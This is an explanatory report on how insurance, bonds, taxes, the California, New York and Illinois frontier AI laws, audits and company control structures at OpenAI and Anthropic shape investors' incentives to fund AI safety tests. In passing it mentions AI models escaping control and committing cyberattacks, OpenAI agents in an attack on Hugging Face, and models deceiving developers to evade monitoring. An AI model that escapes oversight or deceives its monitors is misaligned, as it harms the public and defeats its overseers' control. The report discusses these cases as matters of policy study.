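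All this assumes that the insurer can see how much safer the tests make the model. The next table shows the investors' result, in millions of dollars, if the insurer lowers the premium by only part of the avoided harm.

| Share of the avoided harm that the insurer deducts | Rare large harm | Likely moderate harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | −25 | −25 |
| 50 percent | −5 | −10 |
| 62.5 percent | 0 | −6.25 |
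| 83.3 percent | +8.3 | 0 |
| All | +15 | +5 |

If the insurer cannot observe safety, insurance weakens the investors' incentive to test. They lose the full $25 million on either set of tests, because the insurer pays for the harm whether or not they test. Economists call this loss of caution *moral hazard*. Without insurance, the investors would lose only $6.25 million on the tests for the likely moderate harm, so insurance strengthens their incentive only if the insurer deducts more than 62.5 percent of the avoided harm. For the rare large harm, any deduction above 6.25 percent strengthens the incentive, because the liability cap leaves uninsured investors with so little reason to test, but they still won't approve the tests below 62.5 percent.

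Whether insurance covers harms that emerge late also depends on the type of policy. Trout distinguishes *occurrence-based* policies, which cover incidents during the policy period no matter when the claim arrives, from *claims-made* policies, which cover only claims made while the policy runs. If a model released in year eight causes a harm that comes to light in year ten, a claims-made policy that ended in year nine pays nothing. Insurers have reason to prefer claims-made policies, because occurrence-based ones left them paying for asbestos exposure decades later. Underwriters may also charge too little for slow-moving risks because they win business now and their successors deal with the claims, an incentive much like that of an investor who exits early.

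Yearly premiums can help even if the investors sell their stake after two years. A buyer that cannot interpret a company's test records can still read the company's insurance bill and lower its offer by the premiums it expects to pay.

### Bonds, capital and taxes in the same example

A bond's effect depends on who gets the refund. Suppose the investors must deposit $100 million against the likely moderate harm, and any refund goes to them even if they have sold their shares. The tests raise their chance of a refund by 30 percentage points, which is worth $30 million, so they gain a net $5 million. If the refund goes to the company instead, the investors sell the right to it along with their shares. They are back to losing $6.25 million unless buyers notice that the model is safer.

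Waiting for the refund also weakens the incentive. If a bank holds the deposit for six years at 3 percent interest, an investor who wants a 20 percent annual return values the refund at only $40 million today. The tests then add $12 million to the refund's expected value, and investors lose $13 million on them. A premium due at release avoids this problem.

For the rare large harm, a $100 million bond improves the investors' result only from −22.5 to −20.5, even without discounting. They would break even only with a bond of about $1.1 billion, more than the company sells for in the example. A bond that a startup can afford is therefore too small to make much difference for a catastrophe.

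A capital requirement raises the liability cap but doesn't address investors' early exit. If the company had to keep $2 billion available, its investors would do as well as they would if a law removed the cap, but they would still gain nothing from either set of tests. A company worth $1 billion could hardly keep that much in reserve.

Economic theory does not settle whether capital requirements or insurance work better. According to Trout, some models favour capital requirements when taking care changes the probability of an accident, as the tests do here, and insurance when it changes the accident's size. Trout admits to having only a gut feeling about the leading developers, but doubts that holding more cash would change much there, and expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave about the same if their companies had to hold $20 billion or even $80 billion.

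A risk tax equal to the expected harm has the same effect as the full premium, provided it replaces liability. If the company also remains liable, it pays twice. For the likely moderate harm, the tests would then save the investors $48.75 million in tax and liability, and the investors would approve precautions that cost far more than the $30 million of harm prevented. The state could avoid this by taxing only the harm that the company could not pay for. For the rare large harm, the investors would then gain $13.5 million from the tests. For the likely moderate harm, their result would be the same as under liability alone.

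Trout has proposed a similar charge for disasters too large for commercial insurers, with the money going to safety work. But governments have struggled to match such charges to risk. The US terrorism insurance programme charges essentially flat rates, and a fixed tax on each barrel of oil finances the national oil spill fund. Careful and careless oil companies pay the same tax per barrel, so it may reduce the amount of oil shipped but does not reward care. Trout considers such a fund reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A flat tax on computing power would also fail to reward care, since a developer would owe the same amount whether or not it spent three months on tests.

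Safety spending may also be less effective when a company is pressured into it. Baker considers a case in which each dollar spent because of regulation buys half as much safety as a dollar spent by choice. If that were true of the tests in the worked example, they would reduce expected harm by $20 million or $15 million, and no accurate premium or tax would make them worth their $25 million cost.

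### When insurance makes companies safer

Trout asks when insurance reduces harm overall, compared with liability, markets and self-interest on their own. Insurance can do so only if something already makes companies too careless, insurers can correct it, and the insurers' efforts outweigh the caution lost to moral hazard.

Insurers have the least to correct when a product harms its own users, because customers already avoid faulty products. They have the most to correct when a rare disaster hits outsiders, because companies may be unable to pay, may expect a government rescue, or may not take an unlikely event seriously. Trout's examples include a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes, in a paper dated several months before the attack on Hugging Face.

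Research on pollution broadly fits this view. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, whereas cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm. Monitoring can also help. In a US study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer. But they were already safer than average, so reluctant drivers might respond differently.

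An insurer can require a precaution without working out its exact value. Cyber insurers, for example, often refuse to cover companies that don't use a second login step. If an AI company cannot release a model without insurance and cannot get insurance without tests, its investors must choose between testing and not releasing. The 62.5 and 83 percent thresholds then no longer determine their choice, but the insurer still needs evidence that the company ran the tests properly, perhaps from an independent audit.

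Insurers can also cut their own costs without making anyone safer. Trout cites research showing that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information, and that insurers coached employers to avoid discrimination lawsuits rather than to treat staff better. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covers a whole industry might oppose a new safety method because courts could expect every client to use it. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, but even then insurance does not work well for harms that are diffuse, take decades to appear, or cannot be traced.

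### A narrow mandate with a single insurer

Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory. In the worse version, many companies must buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, and insurers may exclude catastrophes. Insurers would compete for customers and wait for claims data instead of studying the risks. The largest developers would use *captives*, insurance companies that they own and that cover only them. A captive has little reason to contradict its parent company about a launch.

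In the better version, only the few most advanced developers need insurance, but each must have at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. The policy must not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical and biological weapons. The insurer must have a strong financial rating and cannot be a captive insurer.

No insurer sells such a policy. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. Much above $500 million, there would probably be no offers. The government would therefore have to bring about a new insurer, and Trout suggests two kinds:

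- A *mutual* belongs to its policyholders, here the AI developers. It returns surpluses to them, can borrow their engineers, and gives each developer a reason to watch the others, because all of them pay for one member's accident.
- In a *joint underwriting association*, several insurance companies share a risk that none would take alone. Trout expects higher premiums and less work on prevention than in a mutual, and would have the government threaten to create one if the developers fail to cooperate.

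Most of the well-known cases in which insurers made an industry safer involve mutuals, which gives Trout's preference for them some support. But a mutual's members elect its board, and developers who all want to release models quickly could agree to be lenient with one another. Trout hopes the rating requirement would stop them from setting premiums too low.

At a premium of 10 percent of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. Anthropic could easily pay that, and could also pay a $2 billion claim without insurance. For the richest developers, the insurer's inspections and conditions would matter more than its payouts. Trout's employer, an AI insurer, could gain from a mandate, although it did not finance the paper.

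### Who would pay for shared safety research

A developer that pays for a new safety method doesn't receive the savings when rivals copy it, but an insurer that covers all of them does. Suppose the insurer pays $10 million to develop a method that reduces the expected cost of the likely moderate harm by $30 million at each of two developers. The insurer then expects to pay $60 million less in claims, and it doesn't matter to the insurer which developer wins more customers. In a mutual, the developers would share the savings through lower premiums.

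American car insurers jointly finance an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout describes such cooperation as rare, because once one insurer has made a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium. A single insurer would have no such rivals. Requiring AI developers to join a single mutual insurer would in effect force them into a joint research venture.

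The insurer would mainly pay for research that reduces claims on its clients' existing products, such as tests for dangerous abilities or ways to control AI agents that might be untrustworthy. It would have little reason to finance a new way of building AI, so Trout still considers public grants essential.

### What insurers cover in 2026

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning that it sits in older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. A company with silent cover pays no more for a dangerous system than for a safe one. Since 2025, some insurers have begun selling explicit AI cover. The table lists several of the 26 policies and exclusions that *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines.

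| Seller | Start | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | 2018 | Guarantees of how well an AI system performs |
| Armilla | April 2025 | AI liability, up to $25 million since January 2026 |
| AIUC, Trout's employer | July 2025 | Liability for AI agents, up to $50 million, tied to an audit |
| Testudo | January 2026 | AI liability for mid-sized companies |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | March 2026 | AI liability for small businesses |

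Other insurers are excluding AI. On 1 January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard liability wording that Verisk supplies to US insurers. W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion, which extends to professional mistakes and the decisions of company directors. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no state-approved product to replace the lost cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, thinks they are removing AI cover faster than they are adding it, according to an interview reported by Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*.

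Leung and colleagues checked the policies and exclusions against 55 kinds of AI threat. Of the insurer positions that were visible, 52.7 percent were claims of cover, 27.5 percent were unclear and 19.7 percent were exclusions. These figures overstate the protection because the researchers counted insurers' public statements, including advertising, rather than the terms of their contracts.

Insurance coverage limits are also low. If a $50 million policy covered half of the likely moderate harm and its premium fully reflected the tests, the exiting investors would lose about $0.6 million on the tests instead of $6.25 million. For the rare large harm, the same policy would reduce their loss only from $22.5 million to $21.5 million.

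None of the products protects an insurer if one model's failure hits many of the insurer's customers at once. Insurers rely on most customers having no accident in a given year, but more than 80 percent of AI deployments depend on three model providers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers may be able to absorb one very large loss, but cannot readily price a provider's mistake that affects many customers at once.

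Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share incident data and agree on standards. For the most extreme risks, they suggest a mutual insurer for model developers, government support and *catastrophe bonds*, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. Many in the group work for insurers or brokers, and their forecast depends on cooperation that has barely begun.

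### Nuclear power as a precedent

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants until they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory and limited liability for an accident to $560 million, of which private insurers covered $60 million and the government up to $500 million. The insurers formed a joint underwriting association, now called American Nuclear Insurers. Its inspectors rate each plant, and a poor rating adds a surcharge to the premium.

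Trout considers this a success in pricing a rare disaster. A 1981 study calculated that the premiums implied one serious reactor accident in about 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report from 1975 had estimated one in 20,000 years. In 1992, researchers compared both estimates with actual events and found the insurers' figure more accurate.

However, the cap can weaken the incentive to run tests. If the same $560 million limit applied to the rare large harm, the tests would lower an accurate premium by only $11.2 million, and the investors would lose $13.8 million on them. The government's promise to pay may also have made operators less careful. Congress later phased out this promise, and since 1975 plant operators have had to share the losses that exceed a plant's own insurance, though they pay their share only after an accident.

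Insurance did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, though nobody can know how many accidents there would have been without it. The operators created a strong safety institute and a mutual insurer only after that accident. The insurer accepts only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout sees this as a reason to charge AI developers in advance, because the threat of being billed after someone else's accident had not made the nuclear operators cooperate earlier.

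### Unforeseen disasters and small companies

Insurers do much worse with dangers they have not thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, many commercial policies in the United States covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks, which governments and markets had also failed to foresee, cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Trout concludes that insurers price risks fairly well once they have identified them, even with little data, but can be ruinously wrong about risks they have not identified.

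AI also changes faster than claims data can accumulate. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, last year's claims come from agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long. If an insurer thought the rare large harm had a 1 percent chance instead of 5 percent, and the tests reduced that chance by the same two-fifths, the premium would fall by $8 million. The investors would reject the tests because they would lose $17 million on them.

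High premiums could also drive out small companies. At 6 to 10 percent of the limit, $300 million of catastrophe cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. A startup with $24 million in the bank would have to spend most or all of its money on the first premium. Trout would avoid this by limiting the mandate to the most advanced developers, or by requiring less cover from companies that do less business. But small companies are the least able to compensate their victims, so an exemption would leave the liability cap in place for the companies whose cap is lowest.

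## Requiring safety tests, audits and incident reports

A premium or tax can reward safety work only if someone can estimate how much risk the work removes. A government doesn't need that estimate to require AI companies to run certain tests, report accidents and let outside auditors check their work.

These requirements affect investors in two ways. If every company must test for three months before a release, none loses customers to a rival that skips the tests. If companies must report accidents, more harm comes to light while investors still own their shares.

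### Results for the worked example

A rule that delays all rivals equally reduces d, the value lost to rivals, from $15 million to zero. Suppose a reporting rule raises q, the chance of discovery before the exit, from 25 to 60 percent. The investors then bear 80 percent of the liability (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) instead of 62.5 percent. The table shows how much they gain or lose from the tests, in millions of dollars.

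| | Rare large harm | Rare large harm without the liability cap | Likely moderate harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | −22.5 | 0 | −6.25 |
| Reporting | −21.8 | +7 | −1 |
| Equal delay for all rivals | −7.5 | +15 | +8.75 |
| Both | −6.8 | +22 | +14 |

For the likely moderate harm, the common delay makes the tests clearly worthwhile for investors, while reporting alone leaves them $1 million short of breaking even. For the rare large harm, investors lose money on the tests even with both rules, because the company can pay only a tenth of the damage. Reporting achieves much more without the liability cap.

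The rule only needs to bind competitors that would together take a little over two-fifths of the lost business, because investors approve the tests for the likely moderate harm if the delay costs them less than $8.75 million. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the developer never reduces total safety training. But the shared delay still hurts users.

Requiring tests does not guarantee good ones. Suppose a company could comply with superficial tests that cost $2 million and reduce no risk. For the likely moderate harm, the investors would still prefer real tests, which now earn them $8.75 million. For the rare large harm, they would prefer the superficial tests, which lose them only $2 million, compared with $7.5 million for real ones. A regulator therefore has to check most carefully the tests for rare disasters, which are also the hardest to judge.

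The 60 percent figure depends on a large improvement. In the earlier calculation of q, noticing the harm and attributing it would have to take about ten weeks instead of 15 months. A legal reporting deadline of a few days is well within ten weeks, but it starts only when the company learns of the harm, and a company that barely monitors its users will have little to report.

### Three state laws

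California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December but objected to its "broad compliance obligations", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then rewrote the act to resemble California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The same law firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, because the leading developers offer their models in all three states.

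AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025; an unofficial copy of the law), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define frontier models and their developers in nearly identical terms. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company that trains one is a *frontier developer*, and it is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year.

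| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
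| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat |
| List of major owners | None | Large developers | Large developers |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | Yes | None | Yes |

A *safety framework* is a published document explaining how a company manages catastrophic risks. It covers ten topics, including how the company recognises dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then adds, and how it uses outside testers. With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must send the state a summary of any risks found in its internal use of models. That duty could matter for cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased model.

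None of these laws requires three months of tests, or any particular test. A California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 that the bill sets no specific standards for companies' safety plans. Each large developer writes its own rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025, so the laws mainly make an existing practice mandatory.

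They therefore do little to produce the equal delay in the table. A company that promises three months of tests risks a fine if it breaks the promise, while a rival with a vaguer framework can release its model sooner, so companies have a reason to promise less. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The fines are small too. If a large developer promised the tests for the rare large harm and then skipped them, its investors would save $22.5 million and the company would risk a fine of $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Only the $30 million fine would have exceeded the saving. A company that broke its own framework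 could also lose customers or hand evidence to people suing it for negligence.

Enforcement also needs staff. New York's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

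### What companies must report, and who finds out

The reporting duty covers very few harms. All three laws define a *catastrophic risk* as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. A fall in a company's share price does not count as a loss of property.

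Developers must report harm from such a catastrophe and any death or injury that follows the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The rare large harm could qualify, since it would cost $2 billion. The likely moderate harm, a $100 million wave of fraud, would not, because it is too small and criminals would be directing the model. Cutting the investors' loss on those tests to $1 million would therefore take a much broader reporting law. A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot probably falls outside the definition too.

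The attack on Hugging Face is a borderline case. It caused no known injury, so it would meet the legal definition only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company and shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 or more incidents of lost control in California's lawsuit might not meet that definition.

Investors and buyers may not learn of an incident even when a company reports it, because all three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government. Each state will also publish a yearly summary, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, but the summaries will not name companies, so a buyer cannot use them to lower an offer for a particular company's shares.

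California's legislature reasonably justifies the secrecy by saying that releasing a report could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. Publishing the company's name after it has fixed the fault would avoid much of that danger and still inform buyers, but none of the three laws requires it.

The length of the reporting deadline hardly matters to investors. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's 72 hours as considerably shorter than California's 15 days. Receiving a report 12 days sooner could help the authorities contain an attack, but it changes q by only about one percentage point in the earlier calculation.

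#### Employees and directors

California and Illinois also forbid frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for these reports and share them with their officers and directors at least quarterly. California's law already requires such a channel, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine treats it as an Illinois addition.

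The quarterly rule could affect investors directly, because many of them sit on boards. A director who represents a fund would receive the staff's warnings and could not easily deny knowing about them later. But the rule covers only catastrophic dangers, so it would not have applied to the deaths linked to Character.AI.

### Which companies the laws cover

A young startup is almost never covered. Suppose a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ calculations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. The startup from the second section has $24 million in the bank, less than a fifth of that. If it adapts another company's model, it also seems to be exempt, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use.

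| Company | Position under the three laws |
|---|---|
| Seed-stage startup | Almost always exempt |
| Late-stage private company | All the duties if it has a frontier model and enough revenue, as OpenAI does |
| Developer backed by a technology group | All the duties if the group controls it, because their revenues count together |
| Listed developer | All the duties if it has a frontier model and enough revenue, as Anthropic does |

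Based on current sales, OpenAI's annual revenue is more than $40 billion, at least 80 times the revenue threshold, and Anthropic's is a reported $65 billion or more, at least 130 times the threshold (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026, *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*).

Some well-funded companies could have a very large model and little revenue. Adekoya (2025), a review of venture firms' influence on AI safety, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion from Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. A company with that much money could afford the training run long before it had $500 million in sales. It would have to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but not write a safety framework. The fines for missing reports apply only to large developers, so it would face little penalty for neglecting these duties.

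The revenue test also takes effect with a delay. A company whose sales first exceed $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer in 2028, and its early investors may sell their shares in the meantime.

Character.AI would not have been a large developer, since even at its best month's rate, its revenue was only about $64 million a year. Rules for particular products can apply to companies of any size. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) lists companion chatbots and mental health treatment among the uses that states have addressed in separate bills. For a startup that sells an AI friend to teenagers, a companion-chatbot law matters far more than SB 53. Consumer-protection law and ordinary injury lawsuits also apply to small companies.

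New York and Illinois require a large developer that is privately held to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the past five years. If the company in the worked example were large enough, the fund that sold its 20 percent stake in year eight would still be on the list when the harm was discovered in year ten. Neither law makes former owners pay, but the list would help if another law did. A publicly traded company such as Anthropic has to name only owners of 50 percent or more.

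### Auditors who depend on their clients

Illinois is the only one of the three states that will require outside audits. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to all the documents it reasonably needs. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

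Buyers can read an audit, unlike a confidential incident report, so it could help them tell careful companies from careless ones. If it did, they might deduct 80 percent of the not-yet-revealed liability from the price instead of 50 percent. The exiting investors would then gain $0.5 million from the tests for the likely moderate harm, instead of losing $6.25 million. But an Illinois audit covers catastrophic risks, not fraud, and it checks only whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a lax framework can pass.

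The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois forbids either side to hold a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Few companies are large enough to need such an audit. An auditor with four of them as clients, paying equal fees, would lose a quarter of its income from this work if one left over an unfavourable report.

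A public body could reduce this dependence by licensing auditors or assigning them to companies. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license and supervise auditors, though developers would still hire them. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. With licensing, an auditor could lose its license for being too lenient, whereas under the Illinois law it mainly risks its reputation.

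### Whether the rules protect large companies

Much of the work of writing a framework or preparing for an audit costs about the same at a small company as at a large one. If that work cost $5 million a year, OpenAI would spend about 0.01 percent of its revenue on it, and a company just above the threshold would spend 1 percent. The startup with $24 million in the bank would have to spend about a fifth of its cash.

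Some venture investors suspect that safety rules are meant to keep competitors out. Harrison (2025), a partner at the venture firm Contrary, argues in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?* that large AI companies support regulation for this reason. In this account, companies' views on openness and control follow their interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power and have invested in developers of closed models, while Meta favoured free models because it mainly wanted AI to improve its own products.

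That may explain why a company supports a rule, but not what the rule does. The same test applies to Contrary, which earns money when startups grow quickly. Dotan and colleagues describe a different way large developers could profit from fear of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic can sell tools that defend against attacks by AI. The startup founders Dotan and colleagues interviewed were thinking mostly about cybersecurity.

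Andreessen Horowitz makes a broader case in its "Little Tech Agenda". As Adekoya summarises it, open AI development lets many people contribute safeguards, and restrictive rules could stifle progress. Leaders of the firm and of OpenAI formed Leading the Future, a political action committee that raises and spends money on elections to oppose restrictive AI laws. OpenAI is one of the largest AI developers, so its leaders' involvement fits poorly with the idea that large developers want regulation and startups suffer from it.

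When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he accused many in Washington of being "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", the Daily Herald reports. New York's highest fine for a first violation fell by 90% between the original and final versions of the RAISE Act, but that does not show that investors' lobbying caused the reduction. The state laws also face a White House order intended to limit them through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP.

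The thresholds address most of the complaint about startups. A company that has not trained a frontier model has no duties under these laws, and one with less than $500 million of revenue does not need a framework or an audit. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment used revenue instead and narrowed the group. Illinois also phases in its duties, and a company that first becomes large after 2027 has 90 days before it must hire an auditor. The complaint is stronger for a developer just above the threshold, which must do the same paperwork as a company 80 times its size.

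According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the reasoning behind SB 53 is to start with transparency and gather evidence for later regulation. California also expects to revise the thresholds. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. If the price of computing power halved, the training run in the earlier calculation would cost about $69 million, and more startups could cross the threshold. The legislature has also acknowledged that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and need separate legislation.

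## Changing company control and fund terms

The state laws let each large developer write its own safety framework, so what a framework requires depends a good deal on who controls the developer. Some AI companies have given part of that control to people who own no shares. Investors could also change venture fund terms so that a fund's manager loses money when harm appears after an exit.

Even if outsiders control the company, investors still lose money on both sets of tests in the worked example. But a director who counts a dollar of harm to outsiders the same as a dollar of the company's money would approve both, because each set costs the company $25 million, while one prevents $40 million of expected harm and the other prevents $30 million.

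### OpenAI's capped profits and what replaced them

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In March 2019, it set up a for-profit business to raise money, but limited how much investors and employees could earn from it (*capped profit*). *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Gad Weiss, 2026) reports that the first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. Later investors reportedly accepted lower caps, and Microsoft's was rumoured to be 20 times its investment.

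The board of OpenAI's non-profit controlled the business. Most directors held no OpenAI shares, and all had a legal duty to pursue safe AI that benefits humanity. For at least part of this period, only the board could appoint or remove its members. Microsoft had a non-voting observer at board meetings but later gave up the seat.

In late 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control and, reportedly, to lift the profit caps. Weiss cites a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI removing the cap within two years. An open letter, whose signatories included three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025 and completed the change that October.

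The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and according to OpenAI can replace them at any time. Shareholders own ordinary stock that rises in value with the company, so the caps are probably gone, though Weiss avoids saying so outright.

### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, adopted a different arrangement in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who would eventually choose a majority of its directors. The trustees elect their successors for one-year terms, although Anthropic chose the first trustees.

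Since the listing, the trust has elected four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A general shareholder vote elects the other three, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of that vote. Venture investors have lost the seat they used to fill. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred shares chose one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

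| | OpenAI, 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since its listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The non-profit's board | The OpenAI Foundation | The trust (four) and the founders' votes (three) |
| Who can remove them | The non-profit's board | The OpenAI Foundation | The trust for its own four, with a possible staff vote on one |
| What investors keep | Profits up to a cap | A full share of profits | A full share of profits; 49.9 percent of the general vote for ordinary shares, and almost no votes for business partners' shares |

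The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it looks. A board committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for one designated seat, or its removal of that director without alleging misconduct, and let employees decide instead, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. The founders could therefore get their way on a fourth seat if employees supported them. Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

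The trust must also fill its board seats. In October 2026, one of its four seats was vacant, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force at the time.

The trustees' main power is to choose directors who might insist that a model get three more months of tests. They cannot make that decision themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The board has a safety and risk committee, made up of two directors whom the trust chose.

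The founders' special share expires after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in their joint holding company, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The trust's share has no end date. After the founders' share expires, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. Shareholders who wanted a faster release schedule would then need more than one annual election to replace most of the directors they elect.

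A less visible limit is that the trust's original design let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. As of early October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, so outsiders could not check how large that majority had to be or whether the trust had promised to choose directors in a particular way.

### What a public benefit corporation must balance

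Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose written into the company's charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets. A director who counts a dollar of harm to outsiders as 50 cents would value the tests in the worked example at $20 million or $15 million and reject both. That director could still claim to have balanced the interests. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The few listed companies of this kind, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker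 and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller and offer little guidance.

Weiss considers the legal form largely unnecessary. Directors of an ordinary company can already pay for safety if they can plausibly argue that it raises the company's long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them. Venture investors also seldom sue directors, because a reputation for suing would put off other founders. A startup that wants more certainty can ask its investors to promise not to sue.

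Being a public benefit corporation may still matter when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter, which was so high that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run the platform. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern. An AI company might use the same freedom to turn down a buyer who planned to close its safety team.

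Shareholders might pay less for a company that can put other interests ahead of theirs, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, above the $83 offer price, but nobody knows what they would have cost if Anthropic were an ordinary corporation.

### Weiss's objections to outside control

Weiss's first objection is that votes are only one kind of power. A startup also needs money, computing power and skilled staff, and whoever supplies them can pressure directors. Even directors who care only about the public may give in if they expect the company to fail otherwise.

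In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days, Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. The board had all the formal power it needed, but it could not run the company without its employees.

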